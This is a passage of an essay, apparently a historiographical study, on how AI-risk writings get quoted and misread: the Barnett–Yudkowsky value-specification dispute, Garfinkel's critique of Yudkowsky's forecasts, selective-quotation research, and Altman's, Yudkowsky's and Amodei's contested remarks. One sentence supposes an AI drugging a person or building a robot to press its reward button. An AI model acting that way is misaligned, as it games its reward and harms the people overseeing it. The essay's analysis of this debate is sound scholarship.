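Yudkowsky had also rebutted a claim Barnett never made. Barnett pointed out that his essay had explicitly rejected the idea that MIRI expected AI not to understand human values. He suspected that Yudkowsky, after years of hearing worse versions of the argument, was replying to a typical critic instead of to him. Yudkowsky's complaint about his other critics was reasonable. He conceded that MIRI's older explanations didn't stress the difference between predicting and preferring at every point, because nobody had foreseen GPT-4, so nobody had seen the need.

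Another commenter then offered a summary of the disagreement that Barnett accepted. Yudkowsky's side held that human values are a small and complicated target, so an AI won't come to care about them by luck. Barnett's side held that a programmer could now point to them with a short instruction to call GPT and ask it what is good. Someone else objected that an instruction to phone a random number and ask whoever answers is just as short, and nobody thinks that would solve alignment. Others answered that a person on the phone would be slower and less intelligent than the AI, while a language model could be part of the AI itself. By this point they were arguing more about how to build safe AI than about what MIRI used to think.

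In May 2024 Yudkowsky added a note above the original essay, saying that people were misrepresenting it as proof that he had expected superintelligence to struggle to understand human values. He wrote that the essay's example is "not about an Artificial Intelligence literally at all" and that its point is how much information it takes to describe human values. He added that this point is part of a larger argument about what people would need to make a superintelligence want.

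Barnett couldn't tell whether the note was aimed at him, but he replied below the essay that this had never been his thesis. He argued that if people had a reliable function for human values, they would only have to make an AI care about that function, which is a simpler target than everything humans value. Yudkowsky answered that the function would have to exist as something physical. If it were a person pressing a button, for example, the AI might drug the person or build a robot to press it. He also objected to Barnett's use of "outer alignment" for the problem in the essay, because other people had coined the term years after the essay was written.

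Barnett said he was responding to what Yudkowsky had written, because he couldn't know what Yudkowsky had been thinking in 2007. That is a sensible rule for criticising an argument, but Barnett's essay also concluded that people at MIRI "used to think" that specifying values would be hard, and that conclusion requires evidence of what they believed. He could have said only that MIRI had published arguments that specifying values would be hard, which his quotations do establish.

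### What the 2007 essay supports

The two men were often discussing different documents. The table sets out which interpretations the essay can support without help.

| Interpretation | Is it in the 2007 essay? | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| People who write out a wish by hand will leave out things they care about | Yes | None needed |
| It takes a lot of information to describe human values | Yes | None needed |
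| The lesson applies to AI | Strongly implied | Yudkowsky's note puts it inside an argument about superintelligence |
| A superintelligence wouldn't understand human values | No | MIRI's technical agenda assumes that it could |
| It would be hard to get a usable value function even from a system that learns | No | Soares's 2016 paper and MIRI's technical agenda support this |
| The main difficulty is making an AI care | Only hinted at, since a safe genie must share the wisher's values | Soares said so explicitly in a later post |

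Yudkowsky's later account of the essay is slightly too narrow. In a comment, he said it was about how much information people need to supply, not how hard that would be. The essay left open whether they could do it by answering 13,333 yes-or-no questions. But in the essay he also calls trying to write the perfect wish futile, and says that nobody can predict which of their values will turn out to matter. So in 2007 he was claiming that people couldn't write the description by hand. He didn't discuss a machine that learns it from examples, which is what Barnett credited GPT-4 with doing.

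We also can't tell from the essay whether GPT-4 counts against the larger argument, because the same premise fits two different arguments, as a commenter showed. One is that nobody knows how to steer the process that will produce an AI's values, so those values are unlikely to match ours. If it takes N yes-or-no answers to describe our values, an AI with values picked at random has a 1 in 2^N chance of matching them, which is already about one in a million when N = 20. Another commenter pointed out that this argument would work even if human values were far simpler than Yudkowsky said. GPT-4's good answers don't affect it, since they don't show that anyone can steer an AI's values.

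The other argument is that complicated values are harder to point an AI at, so the more complex the values, the more work alignment takes. GPT-4 matters much more to this argument, because people might point an AI at a model's judgments instead of describing their values from scratch. Yudkowsky's 2023 reply is closer to this argument. He said that complexity makes the job harder and more dangerous, but also that better predictions shouldn't make anyone much more hopeful.

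Barnett was therefore right that people at MIRI presented specifying values as a hard, unsolved problem in 2016 and 2017, and Yudkowsky was right that his 2007 essay doesn't show he expected AI to misunderstand people. Their main points were compatible, but they kept arguing for more than a year.

Memory may have made the disagreement worse. One LessWrong reviewer of Barnett's essay suggested that someone who read Yudkowsky's posts in 2024 would know what they said better than someone who had read them in 2008. The same could be true of Yudkowsky himself, since hindsight can distort his memory like anyone else's. But a new reader already knows about GPT-4, and can easily mistake a warning about hand-written rules for a prediction about language models.

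### From one author to a group

A year later, Barnett admitted that his wording had been careless and restated his case. He now described "a common belief among people theorizing about AI safety around 2015, particularly on LessWrong", that an AI would follow its given goal so literally that the result would be disastrous. His original quotations had come almost entirely from people at MIRI. They are good evidence of what those people believed, but he would have needed to sample LessWrong's users to show that the belief was common there.

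A small pair of polls shows how hard that can be, even with a single technical term. Bostrom introduced the "orthogonality thesis", roughly the claim that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any goal. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, an EA Forum post from 2022, complains that people use the name for at least three claims:

- An intelligent AI with hostile or bizarre goals is possible.
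- There is a substantial chance that AI will turn out that way.
- Intelligence tells us almost nothing about goals, so AI is nearly certain to have goals incompatible with ours.

According to the post, the founding papers by Bostrom and Stuart Armstrong argued only for a claim about what is possible, although some of their wording suggests a stronger claim. The post's author polled people on what the thesis implies. In one poll, 14 of 16 chose "no relationship or only an extremely weak relationship" between intelligence and goals. Then someone pointed out that "no relationship" might only mean that one doesn't logically follow from the other. In a reworded poll, 10 of 13 chose answers about what is possible, but an early comment had called the statistical version clearly false, which may have discouraged people from choosing it.

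Respondents to the polls reported what they thought the thesis says, not whether they believed it, and there were too few of them to show much about how people understood it. The author guessed that between 20% and 80% of effective altruists who knew the term took it to mean that intelligence and goals are independent, a range too wide for a historian to tell whether this was a minority or majority interpretation. In 2026 someone arguing about the thesis on LessWrong quoted the 14 out of 16 and left out the objection and the second poll.

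If a LessWrong commenter wrote in 2015 that they accepted the orthogonality thesis, we can't safely attribute Bostrom's argument to them, because they may have believed something much stronger. We also can't safely attribute the stronger claim to Bostrom just because many of his readers held it.

Critics who want to answer a whole movement face the same difficulty. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, complain that there is "no single text that unifies the AI safety community". They chose to answer *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* because it comes closest to a standard case for doom and because they regard Yudkowsky as the movement's central figure. They published the essay on the website of their company, Mechanize, after people had told them that their work would destroy the world, so they had a practical reason to want a single opponent they could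 answer.

Choosing a book solves the problem of what to quote, because Yudkowsky and Soares put their names to it and clearly endorse its conclusion, but it doesn't show who else agrees with them. One reader of the essay on the EA Forum thought the book's argument about AI having alien preferences was a distraction, since a superintelligent human with ordinary selfish preferences would be dangerous too. Another replied that the essay was worth writing because so many people in the community believed the book's argument, but admitted this was only an impression. Even MIRI's researchers gave Bensinger very different probabilities in his 2021 survey.

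The accusation in the 2025 essay also differs from Barnett's earlier one. His 2023 argument depended on MIRI's old claims being definite enough for GPT-4 to count against them. Barnett and colleagues now say that Yudkowsky and Soares always find their theories compatible with new evidence, either by "reinterpreting their past claims" or because those claims were too vague to be proved wrong. They treat the two explanations as equivalent because both make the theory untestable. Historians need to distinguish them, because authors who reinterpret an old claim once believed something definite, which may not be true of authors who were always vague. The only way to tell which explanation is right is to ask what would have counted against each old claim when it was published.

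### Garfinkel's examples

A dated forecast looks like a better test, because everyone can see whether it came true. After "Death with Dignity" frightened many readers, Ben Garfinkel argued in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022) that people should give Yudkowsky's estimates no more weight than those of anyone else who is smart and has thought about AI risk for a long time. He said that Yudkowsky's track record was "at best fairly mixed" and showed a tendency towards dramatic, overconfident views. His main examples were about nanotechnology, the date of AGI and the speed of AI progress.

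In an essay last updated in 1999, Yudkowsky guessed that advanced nanotechnology would arrive "no later than 2010". He thought people were virtually certain to misuse it, and that it could destroy the planet. He wanted superintelligent AI to come first, and Garfinkel understood this to be a large part of why the institute that became MIRI was founded. The 2010 date was for nanotechnology, and extinction would follow only if superintelligence didn't arrive in time. Garfinkel was careful to say that Yudkowsky expected extinction "by default", but a reader could easily shorten this to a prediction that everyone would be dead by 2010.

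The AGI date comes from a 2001 Singularity Institute document, which said that the institute's AI would surpass humans "sometime between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010". One of Garfinkel's critics supplied the rest of the passage, which begins "Our best guess" and ends by saying that this is "only a guess, and heavily contingent on funding levels". The forecast was quoted accurately, and it still counts as a miss because the whole range passed without such an AI. But leaving out the ending makes the forecast sound more confident than it was.

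The third example is from Yudkowsky's debate with Robin Hanson, which began in 2008. Yudkowsky described a small team with some deep insights that builds, in its basement, an AI able to reprogram itself, which soon overtakes everyone else. Hanson thought computing power and accumulated knowledge would matter more. Garfinkel judged that progress since then fit Hanson's side better, because recent AI needed huge amounts of computing power and data.

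Garfinkel also wrote that Yudkowsky had suggested economic output could plausibly grow by twenty orders of magnitude in not much more than a week. Garfinkel's own footnote shows that this figure, the most striking in the example, came from Hanson. Yudkowsky mostly resisted it, replying that "Twenty orders of magnitude in a week doesn't sound right" unless Hanson meant the final stage, after the AI had nanotechnology. He expected that getting the AI to the critical point would take some years. Even so, as Garfinkel says, Yudkowsky was predicting growth vastly faster than anything in history.

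The remaining examples aren't failed forecasts. Garfinkel thought that Yudkowsky had treated some early arguments for AI risk as more decisive than they were, and hadn't acknowledged his mixed record. People in the field still disagree about whether those arguments had gaps, so his confidence in them can't serve as neutral evidence that he was overconfident.

### Who wrote it, and was it a forecast?

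Garfinkel was open about the weaknesses of his post. He called the examples "cherry-picked", said he had only skimmed some of the works he described, and put the chance that he would want to correct something at about 50%. He said that, "to my discredit", he hadn't read "Coding a Transhuman AI", but suspected from a skim that it had held up badly. He also relied partly on old notes about the Hanson debate, which fills a 741-page book. He deserves credit for admitting all this, but the admissions don't make his examples more reliable. A reader who skims will notice the bold sentences and tend to miss the qualifications, which is an especially serious error when the charge is overconfidence.

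Some of the documents came from the Singularity Institute. One introduced Flare, a programming language that its makers hoped to use for building AI, and said "Flare is really good." Garfinkel attributed the overconfidence to Yudkowsky "or whoever was writing the description of the project". The uncertainty about who wrote it is important because an institute's document may be a compromise between several people, or one person's attempt to attract programmers and donors. Until a historian knows who wrote the Flare document, it is evidence about the institute and only weak evidence about Yudkowsky.

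The evidence for the 2001 date is slightly better. *Re: What's in store for 2008?*, a message to the Extropians list from early 2001, quotes a subscriber who wondered what Yudkowsky was counting on "for the 2008 runaway". People who knew his work therefore already thought of 2008 as his own date.

Other dates from the period were targets, not forecasts. In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky set 2010 as the target for completing a self-improving AI, and said that 2005 would be better. He called the plan an "interventionist timeline", meaning that he was describing how to change the future, not projecting it, and said that the target was "not the most likely date". It was probably the deadline for getting ahead of more destructive technologies. Someone who recorded every year mentioned in his early work as a prediction would misclassify this one despite his explanation.

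### Youth and disowned work

Yudkowsky was about twenty when he finished the nanotechnology essay. One critic said that using it against him was like digging up an old school essay, and listed some of his own high school beliefs, including that any nuclear power station was quite likely to explode in a given year. Garfinkel replied that Yudkowsky had thought about the subject a great deal, helped to found an organisation because of it and spent years working on it, so his view was not an idle opinion.

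Garfinkel's reply is a strong argument that Yudkowsky sincerely believed what he wrote, since people rarely reorganise their lives around something they said only to provoke, but it is a weaker argument about how far to trust him now. People's judgment usually changes between twenty and forty, and nobody in the discussion had measured how well the accuracy of early forecasts predicts the accuracy of later ones. Garfinkel said only that the young people he knew seemed likely to keep thinking in much the same style.

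Yudkowsky had also disowned this work. On his website, he asked readers to treat anything from 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person with the same name. This shows that he no longer held those views, but it doesn't change what he believed in 1999. One commenter argued similarly that disavowing a bad prediction doesn't remove it from someone's forecasting record. Another answered, also correctly, that we should trust a person more if they have visibly learned from a mistake.

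Garfinkel hadn't found any place where Yudkowsky discussed what he had learned from his failed predictions. The critic pointed to a passage from an imaginary dialogue in which Yudkowsky brings up "a certain teenaged futurist" who in 1999 had estimated that superhuman AI would arrive in 2020 and predicted a nanotechnology war before 2015. Yudkowsky says there that the young man was plainly wrong and was able to notice it, and that it would be unfair to expect probability distributions from someone writing in 1999, when almost nobody in those circles used them.

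That excuse is only partly convincing. In *The Technological Singularity*, Vinge (2010) recalled saying in 1993 that he would be surprised if the Singularity came before 2005 or after 2030. A range shows readers how uncertain the author is, even though it isn't a full probability distribution, and Vinge gave his range six years before Yudkowsky's essay.

### What cherry-picked misses can show

Three real misses are enough to show that someone has sometimes been wrong. Garfinkel thought this worth showing about Yudkowsky because some people spoke as though he had an exceptional record. But three misses can't show how often he was wrong. Suppose one writer makes 200 confident predictions and gets 90% of them right, while another makes ten and gets 60% right. A critic could find 20 mistakes by the better forecaster and only four by the worse one.

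A critic searching an archive as large as Yudkowsky's would almost certainly find three bad forecasts even if Yudkowsky was well calibrated, meaning that about 90% of the claims he was 90% sure of came true. The critic would also almost certainly find three if Yudkowsky was overconfident. The likelihood ratio is therefore close to 1, so the misses are almost no evidence either way.

Garfinkel's later account of how he found the examples shows that he once had a better argument in mind. A few years earlier, he had read old papers, blog posts and mailing-list discussions to learn the history of the field. He got the impression that at each stage of Yudkowsky's career, one dramatic and confident belief about technology had guided his work, and that these beliefs had turned out to be wrong or overconfident. He meant each example to be the main belief from one stage, and chose those that immediately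 came to mind.

If he could have defended that claim, the examples would have been much stronger evidence. A career has only a few guiding beliefs, so three bad ones out of four would be a large share of the total rather than three out of hundreds. But he realised he couldn't be sure these were the main ones, and thought he might well add more favourable examples on reflection. He didn't want to spend time on a thorough accounting, so he dropped the claim and called the examples cherry-picked.

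He still maintained that the record suggested a substantial bias towards dramatic and overconfident predictions. The post cannot support a claim that strong, because showing a person's general tendency requires typical examples, and he no longer claimed that his were typical. He accepted, though, that he had not done enough to justify his conclusion about how much weight to give Yudkowsky's views.

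Old posts are a biased sample even before anyone selects from them. Yudkowsky published his opinions as a teenager, so critics can quote them, while many of the people who now seem more sensible published nothing at that age. Forecasts with earlier deadlines can also be proved wrong sooner. In 2022, a forecast of AGI by 2010 had already failed, but it was too early to judge one of AGI by 2050. If a forecast of human extinction came true, nobody would be left to record that it was right.

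The AI researcher Richard Ngo raised a related problem in his reply to Garfinkel. Yudkowsky may sound more overconfident than his colleagues because his models are worse, or because he states his inside view while they state an all-things-considered one, and readers can't easily tell which from his tone. Ngo also thought that working on new questions leads to a mixed record, while researchers who never made a big claim have no embarrassing predictions to find.

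Garfinkel replied that being an original thinker doesn't necessarily mean your probabilities deserve extra weight. Rohin Shah agreed with him that the probabilities matter to people making decisions. If AI is 99.99% likely to kill everyone, preventing a pandemic that would end humanity matters in only one future out of 10,000. At 50%, it matters in half of them, so the work is 5,000 times as valuable.

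Ngo thought it better to correct for Yudkowsky's overconfidence than to dismiss him. Suppose Yudkowsky is 90% sure of the claims behind some project and everyone else gives them 10%. Someone who halves his figure to 45% and gives it 30% of the weight gets 0.3 × 0.45 + 0.7 × 0.10, or about 20%. The project would then seem only twice as valuable as it would if they ignored him. Shah objected that this compares beliefs about a single claim, while the value of two projects can differ by a factor of thousands.

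Shah's 99.99% shows how easily an unsupported number can enter such a calculation. When Ngo questioned some of his figures, Shah said he had heard this one second-hand, not from Yudkowsky. He added that Yudkowsky might have been excluding miracles, or that somebody might have misremembered. When he learned that Bensinger didn't think it was Yudkowsky's real figure, he took this as a reason to change his mind.

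### What a fair sample would need

To measure Yudkowsky's record fairly, a historian would have to decide which statements count before looking at how they turned out. The historian could take every message in a fixed set of archives that gives a date or probability for some technology, or a random sample of those messages if there were too many. The selection would then include successful and dull forecasts along with the memorable failures.

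How the misses were selected greatly affects what we can conclude from them. Suppose we randomly pick 20 forecasts that the author made with 90% confidence, and six turn out wrong. A well-calibrated author would average two misses and, if the forecasts are independent, would have six or more only about 1% of the time, so this would be good evidence of overconfidence. But if a critic found the same six misses by searching through 200 such forecasts, the misses wouldn't be evidence of overconfidence, because a well-calibrated author would have about 20.

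The historian would need to record the full wording of each forecast, including any conditions, such as the funding in the 2001 document. Someone who doesn't know the outcomes should decide whether each statement was a forecast, a plan or a joke, and whether Yudkowsky wrote it. Many forecasts would have no stated probability. The historian could record whether those came true, but would have to guess how sure Yudkowsky had been to work out how overconfident he was.

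The sample would also need a comparison group, because forecasting technology is hard and nearly everyone does it badly. In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) found that both experts and non-experts most often predicted AI would arrive in 15 to 25 years. Yudkowsky's 1999 estimate of 2020 was typical, at 21 years away, but the 2001 estimate of 2008 or 2010 was unusually bold, at seven to nine years.

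Other writers of the time gave later dates. Bostrom (1998) argued in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* that superhuman AI would arrive within the first third of the new century. At the end of 2026, his forecast and Vinge's could both still come true. If such AI arrives by 2030, the date Yudkowsky gave in 1999 will have been off by at most ten years, and closer than the date of anyone who said it would take a century. A record of these forecasts should therefore show how far off each date was as well as whether it was right.

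Finally, the historian would have to avoid counting one mistake several times. Yudkowsky wanted to build AI quickly partly because he thought nanotechnology was coming soon, and he thought a small team could do it partly because he expected a few insights to matter more than computing power. His predicted dates for nanotechnology and AGI and his position in the Hanson debate are therefore connected, so they are weaker evidence of a general habit than three unrelated mistakes would be.

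## What happens when a passage is quoted to a new audience

Far more people have read quotations from Altman, Yudkowsky and Amodei than have read the blog posts or heard the interviews the quotations come from. Whoever picks a quotation decides how much of the surrounding text its new readers see, and those readers are seldom the ones the author had in mind.

### The readers a writer imagines

Marwick and boyd (2010), in *I tweet honestly, I tweet passionately*, asked Twitter users whom they pictured reading their tweets. They asked their own followers, a sample of public posters and the owners of the most popular accounts, and got 226 replies from 181 people. Some respondents named friends or fans, and others said they wrote only for themselves. Several pictured an ideal reader who sounded much like themselves, such as "a fellow nerd" or "a room filled with friends". People chose whether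 to reply, so we can't tell how common each way of picturing readers was.

Marwick and boyd point out that very few people read most tweets, but the writer doesn't know who those few are, and they could be anyone. InterPARES Trust, a research project on digital records, quotes their definition of context collapse, in which a site like Twitter "flattens multiple audiences into one". A person who talks differently to a boss, a sister and an old friend has to address all three in the same sentence. Making the account private doesn't solve this, because the approved readers still come from different parts of the writer's life.

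When Dana wrote her comment about paperclips, she was probably writing for a few dozen regulars, however many people visited the site. A historian who works out which readers she had in mind also learns what she thought she could leave unexplained. The best evidence is usually who had been replying to her that month. The original thread is more reliable than copies, since people who repost a tweet often alter it and sometimes drop the author's name.

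Later researchers extended context collapse to time. Sarmiento (2024), in an ethnographic study that included teenagers, lists "distortion of time" alongside the flattening of audiences. In 1999 a message to a mailing list got a few days of attention before newer messages buried it. A search today can return it above something the same person wrote last week, and a hurried reader may take both as current opinions. The reader also knows what became of the author. Bostrom was an unknown student when he wrote his 1996 message, but people now read it as the work of a famous philosopher.

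The two kinds of collapse need different fixes. Adding a date to a quotation clears up much of the confusion about time, but it doesn't help a reader who doesn't know what "paperclips" means.

### Experiments on selective quotation

Matthew McGlone, a communication researcher, has studied "contextomy", the excerpting of words from a passage in a way that distorts the author's meaning. The writer Milton Mayer coined the term to describe how Julius Streicher's Nazi newspaper quoted the Talmud. Advertisers do something similar with less at stake. Advertisements for the film *Seven* quoted a critic's phrase "a small masterpiece", which described the opening credits.

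McGlone published an experiment in 2005 on whether people recover from a misleading excerpt. Readers who saw the excerpt first formed a false impression of the speaker, which still affected how they understood the words after McGlone restored the original context. If that is generally true, a critic who circulates a misleading excerpt creates a false impression that a link to the full text won't entirely correct.

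We can't tell from one experiment how large the effect usually is, but research on corrected information supports the same conclusion. In a well-known 1994 study, Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert had people read a series of reports about a warehouse fire. People first read that a closet contained oil paint and gas cylinders, and later that the closet had been empty. Many remembered the correction but still blamed the paint when asked about the thick smoke. They relied on the paint less if the correction came with another cause for the fire, such as arson.

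These results apply only partly to quotation. Readers had to discard the report about the closet because it was false, but a clipped quotation contains real words that they have to reinterpret. That could be harder, because nobody can deny that the person said them. It could also be easier, because the full passage often supplies the kind of replacement explanation that helped in the warehouse study. Unlike "that was taken out of context," a correction such as "he was explaining why he refused" gives readers something to believe instead.

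Historians usually first see a notorious post as a quotation and look up the thread afterwards, so the excerpt can influence how they read the thread too. A historian who suspects this has happened could give the whole thread to a colleague who has never seen the excerpt and ask what the author seems to think.

### Altman's sentence in the Senate

In May 2023 Altman testified before a Senate subcommittee chaired by Richard Blumenthal. Blumenthal read out a sentence from a 2015 blog post in which Altman called superhuman AI probably the greatest threat to "the continued existence of humanity". Blumenthal then suggested that Altman may have had in mind the effect on jobs, said this was his own biggest nightmare, and asked what Altman's was.

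Blumenthal quoted the whole sentence, and "the continued existence of humanity" would be a strange way to describe unemployment, but he didn't have the rest of the blog post. A few lines later, Altman explained that a machine wouldn't have to be evil to kill everyone, since it might simply not care about people. Anyone who had read that far would have known that Altman wasn't worried about jobs. Without that context, a senator who had spent months hearing from constituents about automation could easily take the sentence as a dramatic way of making their point.

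Altman didn't correct him. He replied that he expected a significant impact on jobs but was optimistic about the new jobs that would appear. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist testifying beside him, then told the senators that he didn't think employment was Altman's worst fear, and that Altman had never told them what was. Altman said his worst fear was that the industry would cause significant harm to the world.

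Blumenthal quoted the passage fairly but misinterpreted it. To his credit, he offered his interpretation as a guess, to the one person who could say whether it was right. His mistake was unusual because it made the author sound less alarmed than he had been. Most famous misquotations make the author sound more alarmed, probably because people have no reason to repeat a tame one.

Altman's reply is poor evidence of what he meant in 2015. He was answering a question about jobs, in front of legislators who could regulate his company, and about two weeks later he signed the public statement on the risk of extinction. A historian with only the hearing transcript might conclude that Altman had accepted Blumenthal's reading.

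### Yudkowsky and the air strikes

In his Time article of March 2023, Yudkowsky argued that governments should stop all large AI training runs, everywhere and indefinitely, under an international agreement with no exceptions for governments or armies. If intelligence showed that a country outside the agreement was building a large cluster of chips, he wrote, governments should fear a shooting war less than a breach of the moratorium, and should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike".

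Many people shortened this to a call for air strikes. That June, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, apparently with the article in mind, wrote that people worried about AI risk were demanding restrictions ranging from a ban on AI development to air strikes on data centres and nuclear war.

Saying that Yudkowsky called for air strikes leaves out the condition. He proposed a ban, to be enforced by an air strike if a government defied it. People who support income tax generally also support prison for those who refuse to pay, but it would be misleading to say that they are calling for prison. The short version also leaves out who would use force. Yudkowsky later said that he had meant states upholding an agreement, not violence by individuals. This fits the article, which discusses governments throughout.

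He proposed that some states attack another for doing something it had never agreed to avoid. His defenders sometimes describe this as enforcing a treaty, but that isn't quite right, because treaties normally bind only the countries that join them, and the country in his example hadn't joined. He did not call for nuclear war, but he did write in a national magazine that nuclear powers should be willing to run some risk of a nuclear exchange to prevent large training runs.

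A fair one-sentence summary is that Yudkowsky wanted a worldwide ban on training powerful AI and thought governments should enforce it by bombing if necessary, even against countries that hadn't agreed to it. "Yudkowsky calls for air strikes" is a bad summary of that policy, but it conveys tolerably well how far he would go, and most people who dislike it wouldn't like the fuller summary much better.

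The passage is weaker evidence of Yudkowsky's credence than it seems to be. Suppose a strike carries a 2% chance of a war that kills half of humanity, an expected loss of 1% of humanity. Someone who thought AI had only a 5% chance of killing everyone, and that the strike would cut this to 3%, would expect the strike to save 2% of humanity, and so could favour it. Yudkowsky's credence was far higher than 5%, but we know that from other sentences in the article.

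A new audience may not take a quotation as the author meant it, even when the quotation keeps the author's condition. Within days of publication, Peter Doocy of Fox News told a White House briefing that, according to an expert at MIRI, "literally everyone on Earth will die" unless there was an indefinite pause in AI development. The press secretary laughed, even though Doocy had included the condition.

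### One label for many authors

In "The TESCREAL Bundle" (2024), the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres attribute an ideology to a network of people. The acronym stands for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Rationalism here means the community around LessWrong. Cosmism is a hope that humanity will spread through space and remake itself with technology, and longtermism is the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority. Gebru and Torres argue that these movements descend in part from twentieth-century eugenics, and that their shared vision of utopia is driving the race to build AGI. They support their argument with passages from many authors over several decades, including Bostrom's 1996 message.

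In several essays, Torres has quoted a passage from the philosopher Nick Beckstead's 2013 dissertation. Beckstead wrote that it now seemed more plausible to him that saving a life in a rich country is "substantially more important" than saving one in a poor country, other things being equal. He reasoned that people in rich countries produce more innovation, so saving them has larger effects on the distant future. Just before this, he had said that the two are about equally important by ordinary humanitarian standards.

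Without that earlier sentence, readers could easily think Beckstead meant that richer people's lives are worth more in themselves, which the full passage rules out. Many people will still find his conclusion repugnant, whatever the reason for it. Critics can fairly say that he found it plausible in 2013, but not that it represents effective altruists in general, who have given large sums to save lives in poor countries.

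Critics of the acronym, such as the sociologist James Hughes and the writer Ozy Brennan, object that it lumps together people who disagree. For example, Yudkowsky wants a worldwide halt to the research that Altman's company exists to do. Hughes, a left-wing transhumanist, also compared the theory behind the acronym to a conspiracy theory, because it treats loose social connections as a common purpose.

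Gebru and Torres have a reasonable answer to part of this. The movements did share people, money and places to talk. Yudkowsky posted on the Extropians list before he founded LessWrong, and Bostrom helped found a transhumanist association before his work on existential risk influenced the longtermists. People who disagree bitterly about whether AGI will save or kill everyone can also share the assumption that it will do one or the other. Historians use labels like "the Enlightenment" for groups who quarrelled at least as much, without implying that every member held every view.

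The quotations support the claim about influence fairly well, because tracing influence mostly requires showing who read and knew whom. They are much weaker evidence of a shared set of beliefs. Suppose 1,000 people move in these circles and each of seven views has 600 supporters. A critic could fill a long paper with sincere quotations for every view. If the views are independent, only about 28 people (0.6⁷ of the group) hold all seven. But the paper could look exactly the same if the same 600 people held all of them. To tell these cases apart, someone would have to sample people and record how many of the views each person holds.

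Each author in such a collection was also answering a different question. The person who put a mailing list message about blunt speech next to a dissertation chapter on the far future and a blog post about start-ups supplied the argument that seems to connect them.

### Amodei on turning decisions over to AI

On 25 November 2026, Mills (2026) reported for Axios, in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, that rival executives were objecting to a view common inside Anthropic. According to her sources, the view was that humanity should surrender some decision-making power to superintelligent AI. The headline on the page referred to "surrendering human free will". Mills listed several of Amodei's past remarks as examples of areas where he thought it would be best for people to step back.

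The most quoted remark comes from a February interview with the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat, and StationLM's *Anthropic's Chief on A.I* (2026) has a transcript. In a discussion of the law, Douthat observed that a society could replace a judge with a future version of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, but might choose not to, so people would decide whether they stayed in charge. Amodei agreed that "in many cases we do want to stay in charge", even in some cases where humans make worse decisions on average. He made an exception for life-critical and safety-critical cases, where "we really want to turn it over". He immediately added that society can only adapt so fast if the result is going to be good, and that this could be one of our defences.

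Earlier in the conversation, he had said he didn't think AI should replace judges. The famous line was therefore an exception to a general preference for human control, and he said it in answer to a question about whether people could keep that control if they wanted it.

Mills did report the general preference in the sentence that introduces her list, so anyone who read the whole article saw both halves. Her summary near the top is less careful. She wrote that Amodei had "said repeatedly" that it would be preferable to turn life-critical decisions over to AI, but he said this in only one of the remarks she listed. She also wrote that he had said AI "should" oversee research and potentially distribute economic resources, but further down the article, the first is something that could happen in laboratories and the second is "one possible future economy".

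The other remarks lost more of their setting:

| Words in Axios | What Amodei was talking about | What the setting changes |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons may be "needed for the defense of democracy" | Why Anthropic wouldn't let the US military use its AI for such weapons | He was explaining a refusal, though he wasn't opposed to the weapons for ever |
| AI systems will be "ordering humans" around | How a biology laboratory might eventually work | He was making a forecast about research, not a recommendation |
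| AI systems could distribute resources by what they think "makes sense to reward in humans" | One way an economy might work if human labour lost its value | He was exploring a possibility, as Mills noted |

The weapons remark shows how a quotation can be accurate and still be a poor example. In CBS News' *Read the full transcript of our interview with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, Amodei says that adversaries may get fully autonomous weapons and that "perhaps" democracies will need them too. Mills kept the "may" and the condition about adversaries. But Amodei then gives two reasons against using the weapons now: present AI is too unreliable, and nobody has worked out who would oversee an army of drones. He later lists the right of officers to decide for themselves how to fight, and "not turn it over completely to a machine", among fundamental American principles.

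That sentence also helps interpret the line from the Douthat interview two weeks earlier. Few decisions are more life-critical than whom to shoot, so if his beliefs were consistent, he can't have meant that AI should take over every life-critical decision. He was more likely thinking of tasks like driving, where a machine that makes fewer mistakes saves lives and hardly anyone minds giving up the decisions.

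The line about ordering humans comes from a November 2024 episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Dario Amodei*). Fridman asks what a typical day would look like for a biologist working with very capable AI. Amodei describes a professor with a thousand AI graduate students, then says that at some point it will "flip around" and the AI systems will be the principal investigators, who run laboratories. He ends, "So I think that's how it'll work on the research side."

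Mills mentioned the professor and the students, though she presented the remark as one about education. *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026), a story from the news agency AFP in The Straits Times, left out the laboratory setting. It reported that in late 2024 Amodei expected AI to become "the leaders" and to give orders to people and to other AIs. Without the laboratory, this sounds like a forecast about who will rule society. AFP also quoted the life-critical line without the half about staying in charge. Even a short article can include both halves, since Mills fitted the second into a single clause.

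Amodei replied on X the same day. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, reported for Newsweek that Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will, and said that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes". He accused Axios of confusing AI governing society with AI completing a particular task from start to finish. Constantin (2026), in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*, adds that Amodei called the first "a terrible idea". He thought the second was clearly desirable in many cases, including some where it would save lives, but that people might need to limit how autonomously AI builds the next generation of AI.

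An Axios spokesperson told Newsweek that the outlet stood by its report, that Mills was "one of the best in the business", and that the report "speaks for itself" and had covered Anthropic's response at length. Mills had included an Anthropic spokesperson's statement that Amodei often argues for human control and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. Including this response is a partial defence of the report, but it leaves open whether the individual remarks supported the conclusions she drew from them.

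Amodei's answer was also incomplete. He denied wanting to surrender free will, a much stronger claim than the one Mills made in the body of her article, where she wrote of "some decision-making power". As AFP pointed out, he didn't address his earlier remarks. Ya Libnan's *Anthropic CEO rejects notion that humans should surrender free will to AI* (2026), a repost of a longer Axios story, quotes him as saying that nobody who had read his writing or interviews carefully "could reasonably conclude that I believe anything different". A careful reader couldn't reasonably conclude that he wants to hand over government to AI, but could still conclude that he wants AI to take over some important decisions, because he said so in February and again, more cautiously, in November.

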